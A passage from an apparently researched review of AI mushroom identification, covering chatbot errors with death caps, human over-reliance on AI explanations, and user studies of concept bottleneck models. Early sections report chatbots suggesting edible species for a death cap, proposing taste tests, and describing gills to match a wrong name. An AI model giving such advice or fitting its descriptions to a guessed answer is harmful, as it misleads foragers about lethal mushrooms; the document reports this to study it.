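A chatbot's follow-up questions also matter. Quesma gave nine models a photograph of a death cap taken from above, which hid the stem and its base. Two named the death cap as a possibility, although one of them rated a different group, the brittlegills, as more likely. Of the other seven, one named only the brittlegill group and six suggested an edible species with a warning. None of these seven mentioned a volva, although three included a question about the base of the stem. At least two proposed tasting a tiny piece and spitting it out, which is a common way to tell brittlegills apart but cannot rule out a death cap.

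These examples show a weakness in letting the first guess decide the next question, but not how often such cases occur, because Quesma chose them for being striking. If a model's first guess is a brittlegill, its next question will be about what separates one brittlegill from another. A key for foragers can require a check for a volva before leading to any edible species with white gills, and a developer could give a chatbot the same rule.

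The software also has to use the answer. Quesma found that the models' accuracy did not improve when they were given the photographs' location, Denmark, even though it should rule out many species. The models may already have been treating the mushrooms as European, or they may have given the location too little weight. Quesma scored the models' first replies, so its results cannot show whether a spore print or a picture of the volva would have led to correct identifications.

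### How reliably programs read features

The eight answers about the brown roll-rim also differ on what the photograph shows. The first question in the three-mushroom key is whether the gills are free or attached. One answer described the gills as free from the stem, another as attached and slightly notched, and a third as running down the stem, which is correct for a roll-rim. The first of these named the shaggy parasol, which has free gills, and the third named the scaly sawgill, whose gills run down the stem.

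The same thing happened with a photograph of the fool's funnel. Most answers described pale gills, but the one that named the field mushroom reported "pink-to-brown" gills, as a field mushroom's would be. A model may misread the gills and therefore give the wrong name, or it may produce the name first and then describe the gills to match. Either way, the forager gets a false description of the gills, which she can catch if she turns the mushroom over and knows what to look for.

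Developers cannot use the bird data in Koh and colleagues' study to measure how often a program misreads features, because every bird of a species has the same feature labels. A program that recognises the species from its head can match the label for belly colour even when the photograph doesn't show the belly.

Labels like these would be dangerous for identifying mushrooms. Every photograph of a death cap would be labeled "volva: present", even when leaves cover the base. A model trained on these labels would learn to report a volva whenever the cap looked like a death cap's. This would be correct for most death caps, and the reported volva would look like separate confirmation of the name. But if an unusually pale death cap resembled a field mushroom, the model would report no volva, and the feature would fail just when a forager needs it. To avoid this, people have to label each photograph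 separately and be able to record that a feature is not visible.

### How reliably people read features

People make mistakes even with the specimen in front of them, as the zoology students did with live woodlice. Experience does not remove the problem, since skilled botanists reported plants that were not there and radiologists disagreed about some of the knee X-rays.

Experts can agree on a mushroom's name and still disagree about whether it is safe to eat, a disagreement that a spore print cannot settle. Quesma took its edible species from Poland's official list of mushrooms that may be sold and its deadly ones from Wikipedia, and found the yellow knight on both lists. People in some countries eat it, while others consider it deadly because it has caused fatal poisonings.

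Most people who use an identification app are not experts. In *Low fungal knowledge and limited identification skills*, Schanz and Remmele (2026) showed pictures of 12 local species to a representative sample of 747 people in Germany. On average, participants named 16.7% of the species, even though the researchers accepted the name of the broader group, and 26% could not name any. They correctly judged whether a species was edible 36% of the time.

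Many of the other answers were "don't know", which is a safe answer for someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom. When participants gave a definite answer, they were right 72.8% of the time. But nearly 29% of their definite answers about poisonous or inedible species were "edible". For the death cap, 67.9% of participants were either wrong or unsure. Schanz and Remmele write in their discussion that two-thirds of participants thought the death cap was edible, but that figure includes people who were unsure.

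In the sample, 45% had gathered mushrooms at some point, and those people did better. The researchers suggest that participants might also have done better with real mushrooms than with pictures. Their study tested whether people recognise species, which is a different skill from reading features. Someone who has never heard of a death cap may still see the sac (volva) at the base of the stem if an app tells her to dig there and shows her what one looks like. There seem to be few good measurements of how often beginners miss a volva or misjudge how gills are attached.

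How much a forager's check reduces the risk depends heavily on this missing number, the rate at which foragers overlook the feature. Suppose a chatbot's answer leaves a 0.27% chance that her mushroom is a death cap, and otherwise it is a field mushroom. She looks for a volva and finds none. If she would overlook the volva on a fraction *m* of death caps, and would almost never imagine one on a field mushroom, the remaining risk is about *m* × 0.27%. A beginner who misses one volva in three would still face a 0.09% risk. To get below the 0.01% limit with this check alone, she could miss no more than about one in 27.

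A spore print makes the task easier. If the same beginner would also misread one death cap print in ten as brown, both checks would fail on about one death cap in 30, and the risk would fall to 0.009%, just under the limit. This assumes the two mistakes are independent. They may well not be, because a forager convinced she has found field mushrooms is more likely to stop digging too soon and to see a pale print as brown.

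## Do explanations help lay people catch a classifier's errors?

A displayed feature can prevent a poisoning only if the user notices that something is wrong and acts on it. To test whether people do, researchers give several groups the same AI answers. One group sees only the answers, which is called label-only support, while the others also see explanations. The groups' behaviour when the AI is wrong matters most for safety. Researchers call accepting a wrong answer over-reliance.

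### Mushroom hunting in Linz

Psychologists and computer scientists at Johannes Kepler University Linz, in Austria, built a game in which players hunt for virtual mushrooms and should pick only the edible ones. An app in the game classifies a picture of each mushroom, and some of its classifications are wrong.

Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, had 410 people play an online mushroom game. Some players saw only the app's answers, while others also saw a heat map of the picture and similar example photographs. The players with explanations made better decisions and trusted the app more appropriately. Some players also received a lesson on how the AI worked. Neither the lesson nor prior knowledge of mushrooms or AI had a detectable effect on players' decisions.

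The team then took the game to a media art festival, where 328 visitors played it on tablets while walking through an artificial indoor forest. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reports that explanations again improved players' judgements of edibility and their choices of what to pick, but this time did not significantly change how much players trusted the app. An overview of the project, *Of Deadly Skullcaps and Amethyst Deceivers* (Hinterreiter, Humer and colleagues, 2023), states that explanations improve decisions by making trust more adequate. The festival result makes that mechanism less certain, although better decisions matter more for safety than reported trust.

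In both experiments, players with explanations saw heat maps and examples together, so it was unclear which had helped. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024; preprint October 2022) compared three types of explanation in an experiment with 501 people. The first was a heat map. The second was a set of nearest neighbours, the example photographs that the network treats as most similar to the new picture. The third was a set of concepts from network dissection, which finds patterns inside a trained network and labels them with the things they respond to.

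The example photographs improved decisions most overall, but the effects varied by mushroom. All the explanations seemed to work especially well when they gave people reason to doubt a wrong answer or trust a right one.

The same type of explanation can therefore help with one mushroom and mislead with the next. Suppose the app calls a death cap a field mushroom. If the example photographs show brown gills and the player's mushroom has white ones, she has a reason to leave it. If the photographs all show pale caps from above, they look like her mushroom and reassure her.

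Photographs helped more than named concepts did in this experiment, which suggests that attaching names to a network's internal patterns is not enough. Network dissection names whatever the network happens to respond to, which may not be what separates a species from its poisonous lookalikes. It also leaves the original classifier in place, so correcting a concept would not change the answer as it can in a concept bottleneck model. The experiment provides little evidence about statements such as "volva: absent", which a forager can disprove by digging. Online players could not dig up a real stem or take a spore print, and they faced no risk of poisoning.

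### Better scores can hide missed errors

Explanations can raise people's scores without helping them catch more errors. If most of an AI's answers are right, anything that makes people accept more of its answers will raise the average score, even if they also accept more of the wrong ones.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, measured the two effects separately. They asked 320 lay people to judge whether an AI had labelled photographs correctly. Some judged everyday objects and animals from the ImageNet collection, and others judged breeds of dog. Everyone saw the AI's label and its confidence, and some also saw a heat map or the three most similar photographs with that label. The table shows how often people judged correctly in a set of unaltered photographs, half of which the AI had mislabelled:

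| Explanation | ImageNet, AI right | ImageNet, AI wrong | Dogs, AI right | Dogs, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Heat map (Extremal Perturbation) | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Three similar photographs | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

On ImageNet, similar photographs helped people catch slightly more errors, while heat maps made almost no difference. On dog images, every kind of explanation made people better at accepting right answers but worse at rejecting wrong ones. People who saw similar photographs caught a third of the errors, compared with 42% for people who saw no explanation.

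Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate people would be if each kind of photograph were as common as in the original collection, where most of the AI's labels are right. By this estimate, people shown similar photographs did best on the dogs, at 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a rule that automatically accepted every label with at least 50% confidence. The explanation with the best overall score also made people miss more errors. In a mushroom app, such an explanation could lead people to eat more edible mushrooms but also cause more poisonings.

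The dog results are probably the better guide to mushroom identification, because dangerous mistakes usually involve species that look alike. When the AI confused two similar breeds, the photographs of the wrong breed often looked right to people who did not know dogs well. Examples may have helped more in Linz because more of the wrong answers came with photographs that looked different, but this is a guess.

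The AI was a ResNet-34, which labelled about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A current classifier would make fewer mistakes, but people might find the remaining ones harder to catch. When the ResNet-34 mislabelled a dog with at least 80% confidence, people caught 26% of the errors without an explanation and 19% when shown similar photographs as an explanation.

*HIVE*, also from 2021, found a similar weakness in heat maps. Participants saw explanations for four possible bird species and had to pick the right one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With GradCAM heat maps, they succeeded 71.2% of the time when the AI had identified the bird correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it had not. With explanations from the patch-comparing type of classifier that Rudin helped to build, they picked the right species for 54.5% of the birds the classifier had identified correctly.

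Later research suggests that, on average, explanations improve performance only slightly compared with AI answers alone. This finding comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which combined results from 27 articles with 7,706 participants. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference, which is compatible with the Linz results if each type helps in some cases and misleads in others.

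Some large experiments have found that explanations help. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025), 4,302 people classified radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. This task may suit lay people better than reading a scan, because a radiologist has already put the findings into words.

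### A transparent formula and a third bathroom

Heat maps and example photographs leave most of a network's calculation hidden. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can see the whole calculation. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its answer. The predictions were the same either way, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

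The simplest formula estimated an apartment's price from only its floor area and number of bathrooms, adding $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. Because it left out the number of bedrooms, it greatly overestimated the price of a test apartment the researchers had invented, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms.

People who saw the two-feature formula were better at guessing the model's predictions. But in the first experiment, people who could see a formula corrected the model's inflated price less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, which used prices one-tenth as high in case New York prices had confused people. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-feature model, although following it more closely would have made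 their estimates more accurate.

The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from noticing that the apartment was unusual. In a third experiment, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. A fourth experiment tested the suspicion more directly by warning some people that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those people corrected the price more, and the harm from showing the formula essentially disappeared.

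The formula was a perfectly faithful explanation because it was the entire model, but it did not help people notice what it left out. An app that displays five features and their weights might similarly distract a forager from a sixth, such as a stem that turns yellow when scratched. A short warning that the specimen is unusual, or that the base of the stem is not visible, might protect her better than the full calculation.

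The experiments also support Rudin's view that experts can find faults by reading a model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented the strange apartment after reading their own formula and seeing that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They had time to look for weaknesses, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. However, pricing apartments is quite different from identifying mushrooms, and the participants could not inspect a real apartment.

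### How long people look at explanations

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and found by accident that people pay little attention to them. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's suggestion and made a final choice. Most also saw the AI's reasons as highlighted data, a bar chart or a written text. The analysis covered 283 people, who each judged 15 students.

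In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and any explanation before making their final choice. One explanation also contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, as a test of whether people were reading. Of those who took the test, 87% missed the instruction.

That figure probably exaggerates the problem. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid the instruction too well. It also came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so participants had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

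Foragers who consult an AI to confirm their own judgement, as the family in Wuhan did, may do the same. They are probably less likely to read a list of features carefully, even though it might contain a mistake that could save them if they noticed it.

When participants' answers differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. They therefore had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, but the AI alone was right about 73% of the time.

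Written explanations persuaded people most. They multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, although they contained the same information as the highlighting and the charts. People with no experience of AI who saw a written explanation switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. These percentages come from small subgroups, but they are worrying for anyone who asks a chatbot about a mushroom, because chatbots usually explain their answers in fluent text.

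Developers can make a classifier's errors harder to catch by aiming for explanations that people find convincing. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) argues against this goal because some convincing explanations will support wrong answers. If an app became better at describing the textbook field mushroom, its explanation would also become more convincing when it misidentified a death cap as a field mushroom.

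### Checking an answer or working it out again

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why some explanations help and most do not. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Their main example is an AI that says a maze has a way out. The user has to solve the maze herself to check this, unless the AI also draws the route, in which case she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

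The benefit depends on checking being cheaper than working out the answer from scratch. Suppose a forager needs *s* minutes to identify a mushroom with a key and *v* minutes to check an app's answer, which is right with probability *a*. If she checks first and uses the key only when the check fails, she spends an average of

*v* + (1 − *a*)*s*

minutes. This is less than *s* only if *v* < *as*. With a key that takes 20 minutes and an app that is right 65% of the time, the check has to take less than 13 minutes. The calculation assumes that the check always gives the right verdict.

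A reliable check can make even a poor AI useful. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a person working alone is right 80% of the time and the AI 10%. If she can always tell whether the AI's answer is right, and solves the problem herself when it isn't, she will be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

They support the theory with a table of 29 earlier comparisons. By their classification, explanations allowed verification in five of them, including maze solving and trivia questions, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. In another 21, explanations did not allow verification and the team did not outperform its better member. In the remaining three, the team did better than either member alone, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores.

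This pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, so the results may have influenced their decisions. They also list heat maps for image classification as a failure, citing Nguyen and colleagues, which is debatable. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, people with the best kind of heat map were right 88.8% of the time, compared with 80.8% for the AI alone and 84.8% for people who saw only the AI's label and confidence.

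### Applying the theory to mushrooms

If an app says "field mushroom, because there is no volva", a forager can check this in a minute by digging up the base of the stem. Finding a volva disproves the name, but finding none does not prove it. This is the reverse of the maze, where a valid route proves that there is a way out and an invalid one leaves the question open. The mushroom check is useful for safety because disproving the name is reason enough to leave the mushroom.

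A heat map that highlights the base of the stem gives her no such statement to check. It might prompt her to dig, but so would a printed instruction. A heat map that highlights the grass can at least show her that the app had a bad reason. Fok and Weld point out that such obvious warnings are rare, because an AI often makes a mistake for a reason that looks sensible. The app's answer might also be right despite the bad reason, and she would have to identify the mushroom from scratch to find out.

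To eat the mushroom safely, she needs to rule out every poisonous lookalike, and one feature seldom does that. Fok and Weld discuss a similar problem, in which a maze has three exits and an AI picks one as the nearest. They expect that drawing the route to that exit would not help people much, but that drawing the shortest route to each of the three would. An app could likewise list the dangerous lookalikes and explain how to exclude each one. *PCNN* (2023) describes a version of this for birds that shows people one example photograph from each of several likely species instead of several examples of the top choice. A mushroom app that did the same could show a death cap beside the field mushroom.

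Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision, which supports the case for a textbook checklist. They put less weight on the difference between quick checks and valuable ones. A spore print is slow, but it is worth the wait when it could prevent a fatal mistake.

### What mycologists did with rules and weights

A person's ability to verify an answer also depends on what she knows. Bobek, Rak and colleagues (2024), in *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans*, interviewed 39 people in Poland about a model that classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous from a table of named features. The participants were mycologists, experienced mushroom enthusiasts and students. The researchers asked them to think aloud as they viewed slides of the model's explanations, which included if-then rules, the weight of each feature, and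 small changes that would reverse the answer.

Students without expert knowledge saw the explanations as a possible source of information about mushrooms, but mostly found them insufficient for understanding the model's answers. Those trained in data analysis commented more often on whether the charts were understandable, and more often expressed confusion. Humanities and social science students commented more often on the colours and design, and expressed more uncertainty and tiredness.

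The experts compared the explanations with what they already knew. All of them objected that whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on its species, so they wanted to identify the species first. Some stopped interpreting the slides and talked about fungal biology instead, either because they could not follow the charts or because they thought the data were useless for identification. The experts' most common reaction was feeling overwhelmed, and they reacted this way more often than the students did. But most also suggested how the model might have linked mushrooms to species, or how better data could improve it.

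The experts were not satisfied with the model, even though it was 99.97% accurate on its dataset and its features had ordinary names. Their objection would also apply to a concept bottleneck model that went from "white gills" and "ring present" to "poisonous" without naming a species. If the app named a species first, an expert could compare the specimen with everything she knew about that species, including features missing from the app's list. A beginner could look up the species and its lookalikes in a field guide. The interviews did not test whether either group would catch more wrong answers this way, since nobody had to identify a mushroom or decide whether to eat one.

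## Do people correct wrong features in a concept bottleneck model?

When people can correct the features in a concept bottleneck model (CBM), they fix some wrong features but leave most of the wrong ones unchanged. Their corrections have also improved their decisions much less than simulations suggested. Most of the evidence comes from two teams that had people make a series of decisions with a working CBM.

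### Fraudulent emails and two sparrows

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people judged whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Most people know more about suspicious emails than about these sparrows, but whether an email has an "operational tone" is more a matter of opinion than whether a bird has a striped chest.

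Each person judged ten items, two of which the model got wrong. One group had no AI support, and another saw only the model's label. A third group saw the label and six features, each marked as detected or not detected. The fourth group could also click on a feature to reverse it and see whether the label changed. Nobody learned during the experiment whether their answers were right. The researchers warned everyone who had AI support that the system made mistakes, and offered a £5 bonus to the five most accurate people in each group.

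The table shows how often people gave the right answer:

| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Fixed features | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Editable features | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

The three approximate figures follow from the other numbers in their rows, and rounding could put them off by four or five points.

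People did better on emails with any kind of AI support than with none. On sparrows, they did better with either kind of features than with no support, but the label alone did not help significantly. In both experiments, people who saw features did not differ significantly overall from people who saw only the label. Someone who copied the model's label every time would have scored 80%, and even the best groups did only slightly better.

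### When the model was wrong

On emails the model got wrong, people with fixed features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label, a barely significant difference. People with no AI did about as well on these emails as people with fixed features. The wrong label seems to have misled people, and the features seem to have offset this without helping people catch more fraud than they would have alone. The group with editable features scored between the other two AI groups and did not differ significantly from either.

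For sparrows, the gains were significant only for birds that the model had named correctly. When the model was wrong, people with no AI seem to have done best, and people with fixed features accepted the wrong label about half the time. The difference between these two groups was not quite significant (*p* = 0.058 after correction for multiple comparisons).

The unaided group's score may overstate how well people do without support. Bogani and colleagues excluded 196 people from the sparrow experiment for failing attention checks, and 130 of them were in the unaided group, perhaps because that group was not used to reading text on the screen. The people who remained may have been unusually careful. After the first 400 participants, the researchers also no longer assigned people entirely at random, so that they could fill the depleted groups, but the results were the same for the first 400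 alone.

Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with dog breeds. The email result is more encouraging, but people already had some idea of what to look for in that task.

### Who edited the features

People who could edit features changed wrongly detected ones more often than correctly detected ones, but they left most of the wrong ones unchanged. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected features and 5% of the correctly detected ones. With emails, they changed 22% and 9%.

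This is partly because 30 of the 86 people in the sparrow group and 31 of the 87 in the email group never edited anything. Those who did edit sparrow features changed about half of the wrong ones. These were favourable conditions, because the researchers had chosen photographs in which every feature was clearly visible, and people had only six features to check.

When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited a feature, accuracy in the sparrow group with editable features rose from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for label-only support (*p* = 0.049). The improvement came mainly from birds the model misclassified, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65%. They conclude that CBMs can outperform opaque support if people interact with them.

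This comparison has a self-selection problem because it sets people who chose to edit against everyone in the label-only group. Those who edited may have been more careful or more interested in birds to begin with. The 30 who never edited must have scored about 77%. The label-only group presumably contained similar people, but it had no edit button, so nobody could identify and exclude them. Comparing everyone as originally assigned avoids this problem, and the difference in that comparison, 83% against 79%, was not significant. The difference between editable and fixed features was one point.

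Bogani and colleagues reply that self-selection is unlikely to explain the whole result, because excluding the same kind of people did not produce a comparable improvement with emails. Their supplementary tables make this reply less convincing. The exclusion raised the odds of a right answer with editable features, relative to label-only support, from 1.39 to 1.89 times for sparrows and from 1.15 to 1.41 times for emails. People were no more accurate on the emails where they edited something (82%) than on the others (83%), so the rise for emails probably reflects who was left in the group.

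Comparing sparrow photographs with and without edits gives better evidence that editing helps. People identified the bird correctly in 88% of the photographs where they edited a feature and in 79% of the rest, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and between photographs. But the instructions also asked people to correct the features when they already agreed with the label, so some edits may have come from people who could see the bird's features well and had already decided what it was.

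Editable features also made people more confident about sparrows than people with no support were, but not about emails. In both experiments, people who had edited features rated the model's ability to outperform a novice lower than the label-only group did. This lower rating could be useful if it leads people to check more, but could also lead them to ignore good advice.

### Rejecting right answers because of wrong features

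A model can name a bird correctly and still get one of its features wrong. Showing the features to users can then cause a mistake, because a user who notices the error may reject the correct name.

Bogani and colleagues looked for this effect in the sparrow experiment. Two of them labelled the features in each photograph by hand, and the team then compared people's answers on birds the model had named correctly. With fixed features, each additional wrong feature multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.72. If 90% of people would accept the right name when every feature was correct, about 87% would accept it with one wrong feature and 82% with two. With editable features, people's accuracy did not fall as the number of wrong features increased.

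The difference between the two groups was significant (*p* = 0.042), but the decline with fixed features was not significant on its own. The analysis was exploratory, and no photograph in it had more than two wrong features. Still, it makes sense that editing would help, because someone who corrects a feature and sees that the label stays the same learns that the mistake did not matter. Without editing, they would have to guess.

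Some of the wrong features may have been wrong only because of how the researchers named them. They trained the model to detect a brown crown and a buff nape (the back of the neck), but to make these easier to understand, they displayed them as "crested head" and "warm-coloured eyebrow", which are different features. The model also detected these two features least reliably. A developer who simplifies technical terms for beginners could easily make the same mistake, for example by displaying "volva" as "swollen base".

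The danger for a forager would be rejecting a correct "death cap" identification because the app got the mushroom's ring wrong. An app could reduce this risk by showing whether it would still identify the mushroom as a death cap after the forager corrected that feature.

### Twelve clinicians and 104 card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested CBMs on skin images and on the card game Blackjack. Twelve clinicians with expertise in dermatology judged whether each of ten photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical features, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified seven of the ten photographs correctly. All the clinicians could change the features with sliders, and half also saw saliency maps.

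The clinicians were right 78.3% of the time, but all of them had the features, so the experiment can't show whether the features helped. The seven clinicians who made edits, 93 in total, were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the five who made none. Clinicians with saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those without, but each group had six people and the difference of four photographs was not significant.

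When clinicians did not edit the features, they agreed with the model 81.8% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time. When they did edit them, they agreed with the model's original answer 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped clinicians match their trust to the model's accuracy. Clinicians may also have edited the features because they already disagreed with the answer.

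The Blackjack experiment had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who each played 14 games with a model suggesting moves. The features were facts about the cards, such as the total value of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Of the eight groups of 13 people, four had a model that chose the best move in 98.9% of its test cases, and four had one that did so in 81.3%. For each model, one group saw only the suggested move, another also saw the features, a third could edit them, and a fourth had saliency maps as well.

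Players who saw features but could not edit them agreed with the model and chose the best move more often than players who saw only its suggestion. Both differences were just significant (*p* = 0.036 and 0.042). Of the 52 players who could edit features, 23 did. When they did, they agreed with the model's first suggestion 76.7% of the time and with its final suggestion 83.3% of the time. But they were not significantly more accurate than players who could have edited features and did not (*p* = 0.195).

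More agreement with the model is not necessarily good, because a player can move the sliders until the model suggests the move she already wanted. This increases agreement without improving her play. Furby and colleagues warn that interventions can lead to over-trust, especially among people who are unsure of their own judgement.

These results are weaker evidence than those from emails and sparrows. The groups were small, and Furby and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which make it easier for a difference in the expected direction to count as significant. Bogani and colleagues also object to the sliders, because a value halfway between yes and no means little when the question is whether a card is worth ten. In their own experiments, people could only switch a feature on or off.

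### Why real corrections gain less than simulated ones

Koh and colleagues' simulated interventions raised accuracy substantially. In the same test, the sparrow model classified 81.4% of 59 test birds correctly from its predicted features and all 59 from the official features of each species. A program that corrected every feature would therefore have raised accuracy by almost 19 points. But letting real people edit the features raised accuracy by one point compared with showing them the same features without an edit button.

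Results with the official features overstate what users can achieve, because those features partly reveal the species. Even a user who corrected every feature perfectly would gain little if wrong features cause few of the model's errors. On 1,000 test emails, the model was 92.3% accurate with its predicted features and about 93% accurate with the dataset's own feature labels. This small difference may be one reason editing the features of emails did not help.

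Real people also make mistakes. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to describe two birds each by 28 kinds of feature, such as wing colour and beak shape, and to state how confident they were in each possible answer. People tended to round high confidence up to certainty and to leave out unlikely answers. When the researchers entered these descriptions into models, some descriptions changed a wrong name for the bird to the right one, and others changed the right name to a wrong one.

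Wrong corrections can lower accuracy more than right ones raise it. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a simulation in which strengthening the features labelled as present in each photograph raised accuracy on birds from 76.5% to 83.2%, although almost 10% of the identifications that had been right became wrong. Strengthening the same number of features in each photograph, but scrambling which ones, lowered accuracy to 53.5%. This loss was more than three times the gain from correct edits. A sensible user would not enter edits as bad as the scrambled ones, but a beginner who confuses two species might enter a whole set of wrong features.

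Making a model more faithful to its features does not solve this problem. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that models whose answers depended more on their features gained more from correct interventions but also lost more from incorrect ones.

In some models, confirming a predicted feature can lower accuracy. *Measuring What Matters* tested interventions on computer-generated pictures of robots. Entering the true features raised the accuracy of an ordinary CBM by 25.4 points and that of a model with concept embeddings by 18.0. Entering the features each model had already predicted, as a user would if she agreed with all of them, left the ordinary CBM's accuracy unchanged but lowered that of the model with embeddings by 16.4 points. An intervention in such a model replaces a mixture of the "present" and "absent" numbers with one of the two sets, so the predictor's input changes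 even when the user only confirms the model's prediction.

Another explanation, from Furby and colleagues, is that people and models weight the same features differently. The clinicians' edits generally improved the accuracy of the feature list or left it unchanged, but only 14 of the 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis. In the earlier formula for a deadly *Amanita*, correcting the volva changes the probability far more than correcting the ring, and a forager could see this if the app displayed the weights. Furby and colleagues' models used a small neural network to get from features to answer, so users could discover which features mattered only by moving the sliders.

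Furby and colleagues counted an edit as a correction if someone moved a feature's slider once, to a value close to yes or no. By this definition, only 48 of the clinicians' 93 edits and 83 of the card players' 243 were corrections. The rest were mostly experiments to see how the model would react, and people often moved the slider back afterwards. A simulation includes none of this exploration. Exploring may help people understand a model, but someone who adopts the answer on the screen when she stops could be worse off than before she started.

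### How many features people can check

Checking a list takes effort, and people do it less well as the list grows. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, divided 125 people into four groups. One group saw example pictures instead of features. The other three went through a list of features for each of ten pictures of scenes and marked which ones were present. Each of these three groups had a list of a different length:

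| Features on the list | Present features that people recognised | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds |

People given the longest list of features spent more time on each picture but less on each feature, about 1.4 seconds compared with 2.2 for the shortest list. The lists mostly named everyday things, such as a bed or a lamp, so people might make more mistakes with unfamiliar terms like "volva". But someone about to eat a mushroom has more reason to be careful than people paid to label pictures.

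The researchers recommend using no more than 32 features, mainly because of what people preferred when they had to choose between simpler and more accurate explanations. In that choice, 82% picked lists of 8, 16 or 32 features, and only 6% picked 64. The recognition results suggest a lower limit, since people missed more than a quarter of the features even with a list of eight. The usual bird model has 112 features, which is far too many by either standard.

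A short list may leave out the feature that separates a species from its poisonous lookalike, so a developer cannot simply cut the list to eight features. The app could keep a longer list and ask about only a few features for each mushroom, as a key does. Bogani and colleagues also suggest showing only some features when there are more than two possible answers, a situation they did not test.

### Models that choose when to ask

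If people often leave wrong features uncorrected and sometimes make correct ones wrong, the software could select when to refer decisions to a person. In *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) train a CBM to either predict each feature or refer it to a person. The model can also refer the final identification.

During training, the model pays a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer of its own. If it asks a person, it pays a fixed cost *λ* for the trouble, plus 1 if the person is wrong. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if

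*P*(person wrong) + *λ* < *P*(model wrong).

Suppose a model would be wrong about a half-hidden volva 30% of the time, a forager holding the mushroom would be wrong 10% of the time, and *λ* is 0.05. The average penalty is 0.15 for asking and 0.30 for not asking, so the model should ask. If the forager has left the base of the stem in the ground and can only guess, the average penalty for asking rises to 0.55, and the model should rely on its own prediction.

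In that second case neither answer is good enough for deciding what to eat, and a mushroom app should decline to name the species. The rule also treats missing a volva and reporting one that isn't there as equally bad. A developer would have to penalize the first mistake much more heavily, which would make the model ask more often when it predicted no volva.

Pugnana and colleagues tested the method on the bird photographs with simulated people, whose mistakes reflected how unsure the original crowdworkers had been. A version of the model that could ask these people about features did no better than one that could ask only for the species. The features were at most about 95% accurate, and the remaining mistakes still affected the identification. The researchers conclude that passing features to people who may get them wrong has no benefit.

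The method looked more useful in one example, a photograph of a sharp-tailed sparrow. The model selected five of the 112 features for checking, including some partly hidden by grass or the bird's pose. Some of the simulated answers were wrong, but together they corrected the identification. The researchers chose this picture as an illustration, so it does not show how often five questions are enough.

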